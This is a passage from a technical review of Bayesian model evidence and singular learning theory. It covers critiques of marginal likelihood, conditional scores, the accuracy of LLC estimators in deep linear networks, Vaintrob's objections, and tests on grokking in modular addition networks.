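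$$\frac{p(D|\text{zero})}{p(D|\text{alternative})} = \sqrt{1+nt^2}\,\exp\left(-\frac{n\bar x^2}{2}\cdot\frac{nt^2}{1+nt^2}\right),$$

where $\bar x$ is the average. An average of 0.25 lies 2.5 standard errors from zero, so a conventional significance test would reject zero at the 5 per cent level. The table gives the Bayes factor at three prior widths. The last column leaves out the first observation's score, on the assumption that this observation was also 0.25.

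| Prior width *t* | Bayes factor for a zero mean | Posterior mean under the alternative | Bayes factor from the last 99 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.248 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 0.250 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 44 | 0.250 | 0.45 |

The same data favour the alternative by about two to one when *t* = 1, but favour zero by 44 to one when *t* = 100. The alternative's posterior mean stays near 0.25 and its standard deviation near 0.1 in all three rows, so its forecast of the 101st observation hardly changes.

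The running score shows that the difference arises at the first observation. With *t* = 100, the alternative spreads its first forecast over hundreds of units and gives a value near zero about a tenth of the density that it gives with *t* = 10. After that observation, the two versions make almost the same forecasts. Without its score, the tenfold gap between them disappears.

Mattei demonstrates the effect on real data, predicting ozone levels in New York from wind speed, temperature and solar radiation. As the prior on the coefficients widens, the posterior probability that each variable matters falls, until all three appear irrelevant.

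Lotfi and colleagues think the probability of data under a prior should depend on the prior, so they don't share many critics' view that this sensitivity is a defect. They object to using that probability to predict how the posterior will perform. In an experiment much like the one above, they built a model with a narrow prior around the wrong mean. It fitted the data poorly but had higher evidence than a well-fitting model with a vague prior.

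### Underfitting, overfitting and missing peaks

People often use evidence to tune a prior as well as to compare finished models, and Lotfi and colleagues describe two ways this can go wrong. One is underfitting, which happens when the best weights are large but some smaller weights fit moderately well. A prior wide enough to reach the best weights also covers many bad ones, which lower the average likelihood, so the prior with the highest evidence may be too narrow to include the best solution. With enough data, the likelihood of the best weights is high enough to make up for the bad ones.

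Overfitting occurs when someone tailors the prior to the data. For modular addition, a prior could put all its probability on one lookup table that has the 4,704 correct training answers and nonsense everywhere else. Its evidence would be 1, the highest possible value, but its answers to new pairs would be worthless. Lotfi and colleagues produced a milder case with a Gaussian process, a model that puts a prior directly on curves. They used a small neural network to set the centre of that prior and trained it to maximise the evidence on 50 points. Outside the range of those points, the model's predictions were wrong but very confident.

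Mattei presents a mathematical argument against this view, a 2016 theorem by Germain and colleagues that gives a guaranteed minimum for a model's expected performance on new data. The guarantee rises with the evidence. Lotfi and colleagues accept the theorem but point out that it requires a prior fixed in advance. A guarantee that covers *k* models has to add $\log k$ to its complexity penalty, and tuning a continuous setting means comparing infinitely many models. A weak guarantee also doesn't imply bad performance. The theorem therefore supports using evidence to choose among a few models specified in advance, but gives little support to the way most people tune networks.

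For networks, the Laplace approximation adds another error. Lotfi and colleagues illustrate it with a model that has one parameter *w* and draws data from a normal distribution with mean $\sin w$. The prior is uniform between −α and α. Because the sine repeats every $2\pi$, widening the prior leaves the proportion of *w* values that fit the data well about the same, so the true evidence stays roughly constant. The Laplace approximation includes only one peak of the posterior. If α doubles, the prior density at that peak halves, and so does the estimated evidence, although the model's predictions have not changed.

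### Experiments on image classifiers

Lotfi and colleagues then repeated Immer and colleagues' comparison with 25 networks of two standard designs, convolutional and residual. The networks classified small photographs from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 into 10 and 100 categories. The researchers varied the prior precision, which is one divided by the variance of the Gaussian prior on each weight. At a precision of 100, networks with higher estimated evidence tended to be more accurate. At lower precisions the correlation was negative, and it became more negative as the precision fell to 0.001, even though the precision had little effect on test accuracy.

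The Laplace formula suggests why. Lowering the precision from 100 to 0.001 makes the prior variance 100,000 times larger, which lowers the log evidence by up to 5.8 nats for every weight that the data constrain. If one network has a million more such weights than another, its log evidence falls by millions of nats more, whatever its accuracy.

When Lotfi and colleagues tuned the precision to maximise the evidence, as Immer and colleagues had done, the correlation across all 25 networks became positive again. With one precision for the whole network, it was still negative among the convolutional networks. Giving each layer its own precision produced a higher correlation. Lotfi and colleagues object that the theory gives no reason to use one precision per layer, and that tuning a separate prior for every weight would break the correlation again. They also trained six networks, with 62,006 to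 about 20 million weights, on 250 to 45,000 images. Evidence correlated positively with test performance when the training set was small and negatively when it was large.

These experiments can't show how much of the failure is due to the evidence itself and how much to the approximation. Lotfi and colleagues reply that they calculated the evidence exactly in the wave and Gaussian-process experiments and found the same kind of mismatch. So exact evidence can be higher for the model that predicts worse. Their result doesn't show how often this would happen among networks with millions of weights, for which nobody can calculate the exact evidence.

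### Scoring only the later examples

Their remedy is to drop the early terms. For a cut-off *m*, the conditional log marginal likelihood is

$$\sum_{i=m}^{n}\log p(D_i|D_1,\dots,D_{i-1},M) = \log p(D_m,\dots,D_n|D_1,\dots,D_{m-1},M).$$

In effect, one forms a posterior from the first $m-1$ examples and uses it as the prior for the rest. In the wave experiment, Lotfi and colleagues conditioned on 85 of the 100 points, and the nine-frequency model scored higher, 28.9 to 11.45. For the image classifiers, they trained each network on 80 per cent of the data, used 5 per cent to rescale the approximate posterior and scored it on the remaining 15 per cent. These scores correlated positively with test accuracy at both high and low precisions. The largest convolutional networks fitted the trend badly because they were accurate but overconfident. The remedy doesn't prevent overfitting, since one can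 tune a prior to the later examples too.

Kirsch (2023) doubts that the conditional score improves on an ordinary validation test, in which one trains on part of the data and measures the loss on the rest. Kirsch raises this doubt in *Bayesian Model Selection* and at greater length in ICLR Blogposts' *On Bayesian Model Selection*. Kirsch also read the code and found that the first version of the image experiments had mistakenly computed a validation loss instead of the conditional marginal likelihood.

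The two quantities differ because the conditional score treats the held-out examples jointly. In an example from Lotfi and colleagues, two settings of the weights are equally probable. One assigns probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 to the correct labels of two images, and the other assigns 0.9 and 0.1. Each correct label has an average probability of 0.5 across the settings, so scoring the images separately gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The joint probability is only 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, because neither setting predicts both labels well.

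Lotfi and colleagues corrected the code. Their reply in the ICLR Blogposts review says that the bug affected one panel of one figure and that the new results were qualitatively the same. Kirsch answers that the validation loss they had accidentally computed tracked test accuracy better than the corrected score does. In the revised paper, the two track it about equally well. Kirsch also ran a small regression with 64 inputs and up to 500 training examples, in which the evidence failed to identify the best of three models. A conditional score based on the second half of the data identified it only after four-fifths of the examples were included.

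Kirsch still agrees with Lotfi and colleagues that evidence is not a good predictor of generalisation, and recommends something close to cross-validation (repeated validation on different splits of the data) for anyone who cares about predictions after training. The case for replacing evidence with the conditional score is weaker than it appeared in the first version of Lotfi and colleagues' paper.

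### An older dispute among statisticians

Statisticians had debated much of this before anyone applied model evidence to deep networks. Robert Kass and Adrian Raftery, whose 1995 review spread the use of Bayes factors, treated them as a measure of the evidence that data provide for a model. Mattei reports that Michael Lavine and Mark Schervish objected in 1999 that a Bayes factor measures only how much the data change the odds, and that Lindley preferred to report the posterior odds. Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi dispute the premise that one of the candidate models is true. They argue that in the social sciences the real process is almost certainly not among the candidates, so it matters little that a method would find the true model if it were there.

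In 1996 James Berger and Luis Pericchi proposed repairing the Bayes factor by using a few observations to turn a vague prior into a usable one and computing the Bayes factor from the rest. The last column of the table above shows the result of doing this with one observation. The Bayes factor settles at 0.45 however wide the prior becomes. Mattei notes that the method requires heavy computation and performs poorly on small samples.

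Fong and Holmes then showed, in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation* (2019), that the log evidence is exactly the sum of *n* cross-validation scores, one for each number *p* of held-out examples from 1 to *n*. Each score is the average log score of a held-out example, taken over all possible ways of holding out *p* of the *n* examples and training on the rest. The sum gives the same weight to *p* = *n*, where the model trains on nothing, as to *p* = 1, where it trains on all but one example. Fong and Holmes recommend starting the score after the model has seen, say, a tenth or a half of the data. This is essentially the conditional score that Lotfi and colleagues later used on networks.

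Watanabe, whose free energy formula underlies the ranking of solutions inside a network, also distinguishes evidence from generalisation. *Bayesian Cross Validation and WAIC for Predictive Prior Design in Regular Asymptotic Theory* (2015) proves that in regular models the prior with the highest evidence doesn't minimise the average loss on new data, even as the data grow without limit. The prior chosen by cross-validation does minimise it in that limit. In an experiment in *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Information Source* (2022), leave-one-out cross-validation also came closer to the best prior setting than minimising the free energy did.

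### When every candidate is wrong

Evidence can also produce near-certainty where none is justified. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and compares two equally wrong theories, one that the probability of heads is 0.6 and the other that it is 0.4. Each head adds 0.405 nats to the log-odds for the first theory, and each tail subtracts the same amount, so the log-odds follow a random walk and tend to move further from zero as the tosses accumulate. After 100 tosses, there is a 27 per cent chance that one theory has a posterior probability above 99 per cent. After 10,000 tosses, the chance is about 91 per cent. A second set of tosses would be just as likely to favour the other theory.

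Biologists who reconstruct evolutionary trees from DNA had long noticed suspiciously high posterior probabilities. In *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (2018), Yang and Zhu show that when the candidate models are nearly equally wrong, Bayesian model selection tends to give one of them a high probability and reject the others. Oelrich and colleagues, in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020), document the same pattern in prominent studies in macroeconomics and neuroscience, where the models did not differ much on other measures of fit. As Mattei puts it, a probability close to one may mean only that a model is less useless than its rivals.

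### Two solutions in one network

Most of these objections concern models with different priors, whereas two solutions in one network share a prior. Local evidence is the right quantity for determining where a Bayesian posterior would put its mass, and Lotfi and colleagues' distinction between judging priors and judging posteriors doesn't count against that use.

The Jeffreys–Lindley penalty largely cancels as well. A Gaussian prior with variance $\sigma^2$ on each of *d* weights has the density

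$$\varphi(w) = (2\pi\sigma^2)^{-d/2}\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert w\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\lVert w\rVert^2$, the squared norm, is the sum of the squared weights. In a network with a million weights, raising the variance from 1 to 10 lowers the first factor by about 1.15 million nats. Both solutions suffer the same loss, so it drops out of their ratio.

The second factor doesn't cancel. If solution *a* has a larger squared norm than solution *b*, the prior favours *b* by

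$$\frac{\lVert w_a\rVert^2-\lVert w_b\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\ \text{nats}.$$

If two solutions in a network with a million weights differ by 2,000 in squared weight norm, which is only 0.002 per weight, a Gaussian prior lowers the log evidence of the one with larger weights by 1,000 nats relative to the other at a variance of 1, and by 100 nats at a variance of 10. With 670,000 training examples, an LLC lower by 50 raises the log evidence by about 670 nats. So if the solution with the larger weights has the lower LLC and the losses are equal, its log evidence is about 330 nats lower than the other's under the first prior and about 570 nats higher under the second.

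In the free energy formula, this prior term belongs to the remainder that doesn't grow with the data, so with enough data the LLC term must outweigh it. But an LLC difference of 50 only reaches 1,000 nats at $e^{20}$ examples, about 485 million. The choice of prior is also far from obvious. If the prior has the same spread as the random starting weights, as Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues suggest, its variance in a layer with 1,000 inputs will often be about 0.001, and a difference of 2 in the squared norm would then change the prior term by 1,000 nats. A ranking based on LLCs alone therefore needs an argument that the weight norms are close, or that the prior is wide enough for the difference not to matter.

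One can't always determine the prior term from a single trained copy either. Rescaling a ReLU unit's incoming and outgoing weights can change their squared norm without changing the function the unit contributes. For example, an incoming weight of 4 and an outgoing weight of 1 give the same function as two weights of 2, but the squared norm is 17 in the first case and 8 in the second. The local evidence integrates over all such equivalent settings in the region, and those with small norms contribute most.

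A version of the $\sin w$ problem also remains. Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, gives a different point in weight space but an identical network. If all 128 units in a layer do different jobs, the solution has 128! such copies. If 64 of the units are idle, and their possible settings count as part of the same region, there are 128!/64! copies. Comparing the posterior probabilities of algorithms, rather than of individual regions, requires adding up the copies, which favours the solution that uses every unit by $\log 64!$, or about 205 nats.

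The running score applies to regions too. The local log evidence of a region *U* is the log of its prior probability plus the score of a Bayesian learner confined to *U*:

$$\log Z_n(U) = \log P(U) + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(D_i|D_1,\dots,D_{i-1},\,w\in U).$$

A region's score must include $P(U)$, because otherwise one could raise the score by shrinking the region around whichever weights fit the training data best, which would again amount to tailoring the prior to the data.

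The free energy formula implies that, once *n* is large, one more example raises the free energy by about $L+\lambda/n$ on average, where *L* is the solution's expected loss. The $\lambda/n$ terms add up to roughly the penalty $\lambda\log n$. If the formula held from the start, half of the penalty at 670,000 examples would have built up within the first 820.

This creates the same kind of gap as in the wave experiment. Suppose again that a simple solution has an LLC lower by 50 and a loss higher by 0.001 nats per example than an accurate one. A learner confined to the accurate solution's region predicts the next example better once 50/*n* falls below 0.001, at 50,000 examples, but the posterior doesn't favour that region until about 670,000. In between, most of the posterior mass lies in the region that predicts worse. On the last fifth of those 670,000 examples alone, the accurate solution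 would lead by about 123 nats, even though the two are level on the full evidence. So even correctly calculating which region holds the most posterior mass doesn't identify the solution that generalises best.

Two solutions can also be wrong in different ways, like the two theories of the coin. Suppose they have the same expected loss on real data, but their losses on a typical example differ by about 0.3 nats, in either direction. Over $n$ examples, these random differences add up to a total of roughly $0.3\sqrt n$ nats. At 670,000 examples that is about 250 nats, less than the 670 from an LLC difference of 50. At ten million examples it is about 950 nats, more than the 806 from the same LLC difference, so chance variation in the training sample could decide which solution ranks higher. These fluctuations vanish only if the two solutions give every training answer the same probability.

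## Does the large-sample formula apply to real networks, and can it be measured?

To use the free energy formula on a real network, researchers have to estimate the LLC by sampling weights. The sampling could be inaccurate, or it could accurately measure a quantity other than the LLC in Watanabe's formula.

### How the estimator works

Lau and colleagues measure how much the training loss rises when the weights wander a little way from the trained ones, $w^*$. Starting at $w^*$, a computer takes thousands of small steps of the form

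$$\Delta w = \frac{\eta}{2}\left[-n\beta\,\nabla\ell_B(w) + \gamma\,(w^*-w)\right] + \text{noise}.$$

Here $\ell_B$ is the average loss on a small random batch of training examples, and the noise has variance $\eta$ in every weight. The first term moves the weights downhill on the loss, the second pulls them back towards $w^*$, and the noise keeps them moving. This method is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). If the steps are small enough and the run is long enough, the weights it visits approximate samples from a posterior with the likelihood raised to the power $\beta$ and a normal prior centred on $w^*$. One discards the early steps, averages the loss over the rest, and calculates

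$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left(\text{average sampled loss} - \ell_n(w^*)\right).$$

Suppose the loss rises as $\tfrac12hw^2$ in one direction. In a regular model, each such direction should add 1/2 to the LLC. The sampled weights have variance $1/(n\beta h+\gamma)$ in that direction, so it actually adds

$$\frac12\cdot\frac{n\beta h}{n\beta h+\gamma}.$$

The table gives this contribution for 10,000 examples and a curvature *h* of 0.01.

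| Power $\beta$ | Pull $\gamma$ = 1 | Pull $\gamma$ = 10 | Pull $\gamma$ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.495 | 0.455 | 0.250 |
| 1/log *n* (about 0.11) | 0.458 | 0.260 | 0.049 |
| 30/*n* (0.003) | 0.115 | 0.015 | 0.001 |

The power $\beta$ controls how far from $w^*$ the loss allows the sampler to go. Lau and colleagues set it to $1/\log n$, as in WBIC. By Watanabe's theory, the estimator's bias then vanishes as $n$ grows, but it can do so slowly. For the loss $w_1^2w_2^2$ on its square, where the LLC is 1/2, a perfect sampler would return about 0.39 with 10,000 examples and 0.42 with a million. In their modular addition experiments, Cullen and colleagues use $\beta = 30/n$ and a pull of 5. They keep these settings fixed across runs and interpret the absolute values of their estimates only "up to an estimator-dependent scale".

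The pull $\gamma$ replaces the small ball around $w^*$ in the definition of the LLC. If the pull is too weak, the sampler can move into a region of lower loss, which can even make the estimate negative. If it is too strong, it outweighs the loss, as the last column of the table shows. Lau and colleagues suggest values from 1 to 10. They conjecture, but have not proved, that replacing the ball with a pull leaves the LLC unchanged under suitable conditions on $\gamma$.

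In their experience, the step size $\eta$ matters most. In the direction above, finite steps inflate the estimate by a factor of $1/(1-\eta(n\beta h+\gamma)/4)$. This factor becomes infinite and the sampler diverges when $\eta(n\beta h+\gamma)$ reaches 4, so the sharpest direction limits the step size. The sampler also needs roughly $1/(\eta(n\beta h+\gamma))$ steps to spread out fully, so the flattest directions determine how long it must run. Runs that are too short give underestimates. Lau and colleagues advise running until the sampled loss stops rising, because even a slow rise can mean a serious underestimate.

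These requirements conflict in large networks. For their largest tests, Lau and colleagues used a million examples, a pull of 1, a step size of 2 × 10⁻⁸ and 50,000 steps. In a direction that doesn't affect the loss, the pull would take about 50 million steps to have its full effect, and a weight moving freely would travel only about 0.03 in 50,000 steps. The length of the run therefore limited the sampler's movement far more than the pull did.

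### Checks against known values

Testing the estimator requires networks whose LLC can be calculated, and the largest of these are deep linear networks. A deep linear network multiplies its input by several weight matrices in turn, with nothing nonlinear in between. It can only compute what a single matrix could, but many sets of matrices have the same product, so the model is singular. In 2024 Miki Aoyagi published a formula for its learning coefficient.

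Lau and colleagues generated random deep linear networks with about a thousand to a hundred million weights, and their estimates followed Aoyagi's formula across that range. The estimates stayed accurate when sampling started from trained weights instead of a known perfect solution. They report 99 or 100 runs at each size up to a million weights, but 93 at ten million and 54 at a hundred million. Computing power limited the number of runs, and some runs failed because the sampler diverged.

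Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest LLC among all the perfect solutions, but in this test Lau and colleagues sampled around random ones, which could have higher LLCs. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, avoided this mismatch by constructing solutions whose own LLCs they could calculate. Some were the most degenerate solutions possible, in networks of up to a hundred million weights. Others were more typical, but calculating their LLCs was feasible only in networks of up to about 10,000 weights.

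They compared SGLD with four other samplers, two of which, RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD, adapt the step size to each weight. At the most degenerate solutions in networks of about ten million weights, every sampler had an average error near zero at some step size. But at the step sizes where SGLD was accurate, a significant fraction of its runs diverged. The two adaptive samplers were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and were also better at putting pairs of solutions in the right order.

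In the smaller networks, SGLD estimated the LLC accurately at typical solutions but underestimated it at the most degenerate ones. The adaptive samplers systematically overestimated it at typical solutions. Both errors make a highly degenerate solution look simpler, relative to a typical one, than it is. If a generalising solution is more degenerate than a memorising one, the same bias could exaggerate the difference in their complexity.

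No theorem guarantees that these samplers converge. Hitchcock and Hoogland cite a proof that Langevin sampling with fixed steps diverges if the gradient grows faster than linearly as the weights grow. In a deep linear network with *N* layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2*N*, so its gradient grows too fast whenever there are two or more layers. The runs still give good local estimates, and Hitchcock and Hoogland call the explanation an open problem. They think it depends on what limits the region a sampler explores in practice. They also acknowledge that their experiments don't meet the conditions of Watanabe's theorem, because they use a pull instead of a bounded region.

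Deep linear networks are also an easier test than ordinary networks in one respect. Their LLC is always half the number of independent directions in which the weights can leave the set of perfect solutions. In other models the LLC can be lower, so accurate estimates in deep linear networks don't show that a sampler can handle every kind of degeneracy.

In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) tested the estimator on two simpler models. One was a network that multiplies 100 inputs by two matrices whose product has rank *r*. The theoretical LLC is $100r - 0.5r^2$, and the curve fitted to the estimates was $87.3r - 0.43r^2$ plus a constant. The fitted curve has the right shape, but its coefficients are 13 to 14 per cent too low.

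The other was a polynomial of degree up to about 1,000, with inputs restricted to an interval around zero. This is a regular model, so its LLC should be about half its degree, but the estimates were lower, and narrower intervals lowered them further. Restricting the inputs can't make the model singular, contrary to Lakkapragada's suggestion, because two different polynomials never agree on a whole interval. The pull is a more likely cause of the low estimates. If the inputs are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, the coefficient of $x^5$ affects the loss so little that, with 500 examples, a pull of 1 and the standard $\beta$, it adds about 0.007 to the estimate instead of 0.5.

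### Image classifiers and language models

For ordinary networks, nobody knows the true LLC, so researchers can only compare estimates. Lau and colleagues did this for ResNet18 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were each associated with a lower estimated LLC and higher test accuracy, even though the training loss had fallen to zero in most runs. They tuned the sampler once for each set of runs, kept its settings fixed, and removed the few runs that diverged or gave negative estimates. The results support a claim about the networks' relative complexity under the same sampler settings, but don't show that any estimate equals the true LLC.

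Hitchcock and Hoogland tried SGLD and RMSPropSGLD on a small four-layer transformer language model trained on general text. They estimated the LLC of individual attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, by sampling only one head's weights at a time. RMSPropSGLD gave consistent LLC curves over training at several step sizes, while SGLD did not. When the step size was too large, RMSPropSGLD failed outright, but SGLD could return a plausible but wrong estimate with no warning.

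Hitchcock and Hoogland report that other researchers have used such estimates in language models with up to about a hundred million weights, which is very small by current standards. Stable curves are also weaker evidence than agreement with a known value, since a sampler can be consistently wrong.

### Vaintrob's objection

Even a perfect sampler would not settle whether the formula applies. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* (2025), where SLT stands for singular learning theory, Dmitry Vaintrob accepts that Watanabe's result is true for any fixed network once *n* is large enough. But he objects that real networks may be far from that point, for two reasons.

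One problem is that the theory holds the number of weights fixed while the data grow, but real networks have a great many weights relative to their training data. Vaintrob argues that, in the worst case, the number of examples needed to guarantee that the formula holds grows exponentially with some power of the number of weights.

The singularity also has to be exact. Among all possible loss functions, those with extra degeneracy at a minimum have measure zero, just as a number drawn at random from an interval has probability zero of being exactly zero. Redundancies built into the network's design, such as the rescaling of ReLU units, are exact whatever the data, but Vaintrob considers their contribution small compared with the effects researchers measure. The more interesting degeneracies, which come from how a network solves its task, are usually only approximate, because the network may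 represent a curve imperfectly, for example, or its arithmetic may have limited precision.

Adding one millionth of $w_1^2+w_2^2$ to the loss $w_1^2w_2^2$ turns its minimum into an ordinary quadratic bowl and doubles the true LLC from 1/2 to 1. But with a million examples and the standard $\beta$, a perfect sampler would still return about 0.4, and the estimate would not reach 0.9 until about 30 trillion examples. At any realistic sample size, the original singular loss, though only an approximation to the new one, describes the posterior better than the true LLC does.

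This example also suggests a defence of the theory, which is that researchers may always be able to find a nearby singular loss that describes the posterior at the sample sizes they care about. Vaintrob agrees that worst-case arguments are weak on their own, since many approximations work far better in practice than theory guarantees. The essay therefore gives two cases in which, Vaintrob says, no such singular approximation works, even to first order.

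### Modular addition as a mean-field problem

In the first case, a two-layer network learns modular addition with a squared-error loss. Vaintrob uses a mean-field analysis, a method from physics for systems with many interacting parts. Each hidden neuron depends on the others only through their combined output, which hardly varies when there are many neurons. One can then treat the neurons as independent draws from a single probability distribution and calculate that distribution.

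On this account, each neuron's incoming weights are a random draw, and the trained network isn't near one special setting of the weights. The network gets approximately the right answers because the errors of many neurons average out. With 1,000 independent neurons, for example, the random error in their average is about 3 per cent of the error in one. To first order, the free energy is what it would be if each neuron had a fixed number of degrees of freedom. The coefficient in the free energy is a numerical integral over the distribution of neurons, whereas the LLC is always a rational number. Vaintrob reports that experiments confirm the prediction, and that in an idealised version it holds until the number of examples is exponential in the number of neurons.

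Physicists have also used this approach to explain grokking. *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) treats the sudden change as a first-order phase transition, like the freezing of water. According to the summary in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), the effective potential, a kind of free energy for the network's large-scale state, has one minimum for memorising and one for generalising. As regularisation or training time increases, the generalising minimum becomes the more stable one and the network jumps to it. So a theory that doesn't use singularities can also predict a sharp switch between two solutions, which the previous sections derived from competing LLCs.

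Cullen and colleagues derive an LLC for similar networks, whose hidden neurons square their inputs. For addition modulo *p*, each neuron has 3*p* weights and adds $(3p-1)/2$ to the LLC of a generic generalising solution. When *p* = 53, that is 79, just below half the number of weights, 79.5. The difference comes from a rescaling of each neuron that leaves the function unchanged, so it fits Vaintrob's claim that exact redundancies matter little. Their LLC estimates rise in proportion to the number of neurons, as the formula predicts. But a fixed number of degrees of freedom per neuron would produce the same pattern, so this result can't distinguish between the two theories.

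Changing $\beta$ would be a better test. If the singular formula holds, the estimate should level off at a constant as $n\beta$ grows, apart from small corrections. Vaintrob says estimates don't behave this way in the regimes of interest, but the essay includes no measurements.

### Low-rank factorisation

The second case approximates a large matrix by the product of two thinner ones. LoRA, a widely used method for adapting language models, works with products of this kind. The large matrix's singular values measure how strongly it acts in each of a set of perpendicular directions. If some of them are exactly zero, the best approximation is a degenerate point and the theory predicts its free energy. The prediction also requires a clear gap between the zeros and the other singular values, and *n* must be much larger than one over the square of the smallest nonzero singular value.

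In trained networks, most singular values instead decline gradually. Vaintrob takes the *i*th to be about $i^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0.3 and 0.5. If $\alpha$ = 0.4, the 101st is only 0.4 per cent smaller than the 100th, so there is no natural cutoff for treating them as zero. As a rough guide, a singular value can be distinguished from zero once its square exceeds some constant divided by *n*. With ten times as much data, about 18 times as many singular values can be distinguished from zero, until all of them can be. The effective complexity grows with the data up to that point, so no single LLC can describe it.

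Vaintrob says that the singular prediction gets even the power law of the free energy wrong here, but omits most of the mathematics. Vaintrob also acknowledges two possible replies, that the singular values that don't follow the power law might contribute most, or that factorising one matrix might be a poor model of how whole networks learn. LoRA keeps a network's original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them, usually in many layers at once, while this analysis factorises a single weight matrix.

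Vaintrob doubts that real networks have these singularities. Lakkapragada's fairly accurate estimates for matrix products don't settle the question, because the redundancy in that experiment is exact. One can always multiply one matrix by an invertible matrix and the other by its inverse without changing the product. Hitchcock and Hoogland's most degenerate solutions also have singular values that are exactly zero by construction. Both experiments test whether a sampler can measure a singularity that is already known to exist.

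### Measurement and confirmation

Vaintrob still sees the estimates as meaningful physical measurements. In physical terms, the total loss is an energy and $1/\beta$ is a temperature, so $\hat\lambda$ is the energy above the minimum divided by the temperature. Vaintrob calls this a heat capacity, which physicists measure in many materials without assuming anything about singularities. He praises several results from Timaeus, including measurements of how a network responds to small changes in its training data, but classes them as thermodynamic measurements that would make sense whether or not singular learning theory described the network. A fall in $\hat\lambda$ during grokking would therefore be a real finding about the network, but it wouldn't confirm Watanabe's formula.

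The theory's proponents concede part of this. Lau and colleagues say that their estimates for ordinary networks are useful mainly for comparing models in a shared context. Cullen and colleagues object that phase-transition accounts of grokking don't by themselves provide a singular-geometric criterion for comparing competing solutions. That objection is fair but incomplete, because comparing solutions by their LLC is useful only if the LLC describes the posterior at the sample size in question. None of these papers works through the factorisation example.

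### What an estimate means without the formula

If the formula fails, $\hat\lambda$ still measures how sensitive the training loss is to random changes in the weights at one temperature. Comparing $\hat\lambda$ for two solutions under identical settings shows which solution's loss is less sensitive to these changes, but not, by itself, which solution has the higher local evidence.

One can recover the evidence without assuming anything about singularities by measuring $\hat\lambda$ at many temperatures. Let $\hat\lambda(\beta)$ be the value from a perfect sampler at power $\beta$. If the prior is the normal distribution that the pull creates around $w^*$, the local free energy is exactly

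$$F = n\ell_n(w^*) + \int_0^1 \frac{\hat\lambda(\beta)}{\beta}\,d\beta.$$

If $\hat\lambda(\beta)$ is close to a constant $\lambda$ from about $\beta = 1/n$ up to 1, and negligible below that, the integral is about $\lambda\log n$, as in Watanabe's formula. If it varies over that range, a measurement at a single $\beta$ can be badly misleading. Comparing solutions under the network's actual prior would also require correcting for the difference between that prior and the pull.

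Two solutions with the same training loss and the same estimated LLC can have different evidence. For instance, with 10,000 examples and a pull of 1, one solution might have 100 directions with a curvature of 1 and the other 200 directions with a curvature of about 0.0009, with all other directions flat. At the standard $\beta$, both have an estimated LLC of 50, so the usual method would give each a complexity penalty of about 461 nats. The integral gives 461 nats for the first but only 232 for the second, so the second solution's evidence is higher by about 228 nats. Watanabe's theorem still guarantees that some single power would give the right answer for the second solution, but that power is about 0.32 instead of the standard 0.11, and finding it requires knowing how $\hat\lambda$ changes with temperature.

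## Does evidence favour general rules over memorised answers? Tests on modular addition

Even if LLC estimates are unreliable as absolute numbers, they may still show whether a network's weights can vary more without raising the loss when it has learned a general rule than when it has memorised answers. Researchers have tested this on modular addition.

### Addition tables and random tables

In 2023, Nina Panickssery and Dmitry Vaintrob trained small networks on addition modulo *p* for a range of primes *p* and estimated the LLC of those that generalised. The estimates grew almost linearly with *p*, at roughly 8*p*. This result inspired Lakkapragada's tests on polynomials and matrix products.

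To get networks that could only memorise, Panickssery and Vaintrob replaced the addition table with random answers, requiring only that *a* and *b* give the same answer in either order. The estimates grew roughly with the square of *p*. For tables up to 25 × 25, they were close to 0.8*p*² plus a constant, where 0.8 was also the fraction of the table in the training set. At *p* = 23, 8*p* is 184 and 0.8*p*² is 423. The quadratic fit got worse on larger tables, probably because the networks were too small to memorise so many answers.

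This pattern makes sense if a rule needs a few coordinates for each of the *p* symbols, while memorising needs something extra for each pair. But the two groups of networks learned different tasks. The LLC depends on the data as well as the weights, so the higher estimates could reflect the complexity of a random table rather than the complexity of memorising an addition table.

Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares*, show how much generalisation depends on the task. They took the addition table modulo 97 and shuffled the labels of its rows, columns and answers. The result looks random, and writing it as a polynomial takes 9,118 terms, but it has the same structure as addition. In all 30 runs on ten such tables, the networks memorised and then generalised, with a median held-out accuracy of 1.000. They also trained 24 networks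 on randomly assembled Latin squares, tables in which every answer appears exactly once in each row and column. Those networks fitted their training cells but got less than 0.14 per cent of the others right, when guessing would get about 1 per cent. They could do worse than chance because repeating an answer from the same row or column is always wrong.

Gu and colleagues also prove that, as tables grow, no method that sees only a fixed fraction of the cells can reliably fill in a random Latin square to any fixed accuracy. A table of random answers has even less structure, apart from its symmetry. It has no general rule that a network could learn instead of memorising the answers, so Panickssery and Vaintrob's comparison can't show which of the two the evidence favours when a network could learn either.

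A cleaner test would compare both kinds of solution on one task, in networks of the same design. Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, trained suitable networks with 1,024 hidden neurons on addition modulo 127, using 20 per cent of the table. Learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 led to general solutions made of sines and cosines, while a rate of 0.005 led to solutions that did not generalise. Following a single network as it groks would also keep the task and design fixed.

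### An estimate that falls as the network generalises

Cullen and colleagues did this with a two-layer network whose *K* hidden neurons square their inputs. Its score for answer *c* is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{K} v_{cj}\,(w_{aj}+u_{bj})^2.$$

Each neuron *j* adds a weight for *a* to a weight for *b*, squares the sum and passes the result to every possible answer. The square contains the product $w_{aj}u_{bj}$, which the network needs to combine sines and cosines of the two inputs. Training minimises squared error after subtracting averages, so fitting a constant doesn't reduce the error.

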